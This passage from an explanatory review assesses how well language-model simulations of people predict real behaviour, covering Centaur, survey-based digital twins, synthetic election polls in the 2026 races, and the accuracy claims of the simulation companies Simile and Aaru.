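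*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also reports that when Centaur played the task by itself, its simulated players included planners, repeaters and players who mixed the two strategies, in proportions similar to those among real participants. Most prompted models do worse because they tend to simulate players who all behave alike.

Most criticism of Centaur is about whether it explains behaviour, rather than how well it predicts it. The LAPITHS critique points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead in the two-step task. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data that did not come from people. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that such a model applies to human behaviour in general.

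A forecaster can use an accurate prediction without knowing how the model produced it, but without that knowledge nobody can say in advance whether the model's predictions will stay accurate when circumstances change. Centaur's training data also come from experiments, in which people typically make many similar choices in quick succession. Predicting those choices well is weak evidence that a model could predict whether someone will still be exercising in three months.

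### Surveys or past behaviour as input

Past behaviour often predicts people's later behaviour better than their stated intentions do. To test whether this also holds for simulated people, an experiment could give a language model a person's survey answers in one version and their recorded purchases or votes in another, then compare how well each version predicts the same later acts. Recent studies come close to parts of this experiment, but none of those described here makes the full comparison.

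*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used survey answers to predict whether people would buy 40 products at given prices. It tested the method on new people and new products, which is a demanding check, but the purchases were only answers to survey questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built digital twins from a long-running survey of German households. It concludes that companies could do the same with customer records and loyalty programmes. That is plausible, but the study did not test it, and the household survey has few questions like those marketers ask.

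Elections are a better test because the votes are real and a model cannot have learned the result in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used GPT-6 Sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states. The researchers finalised their forecasts five weeks before the November 2026 vote and compared them with preliminary results.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
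|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners correctly predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Much of the difference comes from the simulation's stronger lean. Without each method's average lean, the errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points, and with only 14 races, that remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result, but it fixed the forecasts beforehand, which left it little room to choose a favourable comparison.

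The simulation was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A profile gives few clues about how such people will vote, and their turnout is also hard to predict.

A simulation of the 2026 House elections leaned the other way. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated voters life stories, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news. The simulated voters' answers about turnout and candidates implied a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The extra detail had moved the estimate towards the Democrats and well past the polling average. Because the two simulations leaned in opposite directions, a forecaster could not correct both by subtracting the same amount.

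### What companies claim

Companies that sell simulations make much stronger claims than these tests support. Simile, co-founded by three of the researchers on the study of 1,052 Americans, says it is building a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation". According to Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, investors valued the company at $2 billion in July 2026, and the company claims to be 85 to 99 per cent accurate. These accuracy figures are the company's own, and they are hard to interpret without knowing what the model predicted and how well a simple guess would have done.

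Daily Research News' *Prediction Tech Company Simile Launches with $100m* (2026) reports that Simile trained its model on transaction data and the results of published experiments as well as interviews. But Simile's validation work with Gallup, a polling company, compares simulated answers with those of real panel members. In early tests, the two were close enough for Gallup to continue, particularly on topics that the original interviews had covered. This supports using the model to estimate survey results but does not show that it can predict what people do. In the founders' study, richer self-reports improved predictions of survey answers but not of choices in the paid games.

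The difference between what people say and what they do matters for some of Simile's customers. Dina reports that the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 digital twins to look for ways to get patients to take their medicine. Many patients intend to take it and then forget, so a simulation could reproduce their answers perfectly and still lead CVS to the wrong solution. Checking the simulation against prescription refills would test it better than another survey would.

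Aaru, a competitor, bases its sales pitch on the intention–behaviour gap. In *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026), co-founder Ned Koh says the company trains its models on behaviour, such as purchases and election results, because people's survey answers are unreliable. He cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 82 per cent of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh puts the real figure at 20 to 30 per cent. Among Aaru's simulated respondents, the figure was about 40 per cent.

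By Koh's figures, the simulation was wrong by 10 to 20 percentage points and the survey by 52 to 62. A simulation of behaviour should offer this kind of improvement, but this is a single example chosen by the company. The model may also have learned from published articles that heirs often change wealth managers. Koh did not disclose how the system works, so outsiders cannot tell whether training on behaviour made it more accurate.

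Aaru's usual demonstration is also a poor test of its main claim. According to Roytburg, Aaru reruns a client's old survey without seeing the results and then compares the answers. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) reports that Aaru's simulation of the EY survey closely matched the original. Yet on the question about wealth managers, the two differed by about 42 points, which Koh presents as a success. Agreement with a survey is good evidence only if the survey was right, and to check that, clients need records of what people did.

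Aaru's election forecasts can be checked against actual results. Roytburg reports that the company's simulation of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count, while Huxiu reports that its forecast of the 2024 US election was wrong. Two results are too few to judge Aaru's accuracy, especially if the company can choose which forecasts to publicise.

In *Predicting human behaviour*, Stafford doubts that more data would make such claims credible. Drawing on a talk by the researcher Dokyun Lee, he argues that models reproduce patterns in what people have already done and written but do not capture why people act, so they would be useless in truly new situations, where nobody has the data to check them.

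Language models have predicted behaviour in some new cases. Manning and Horton's simulated players predicted choices in games drawn at random from a large set, and GPT-4 predicted the results of experiments that were not yet public when its training ended. But the new cases in both tests resembled old ones, so the results do not show that a model can predict behaviour in "any situation". A company can also test its model on new events by publishing forecasts before the outcome is known, as researchers do when they preregister a study. For a product launch, it would state expected sales in advance and later compare them with actual sales.
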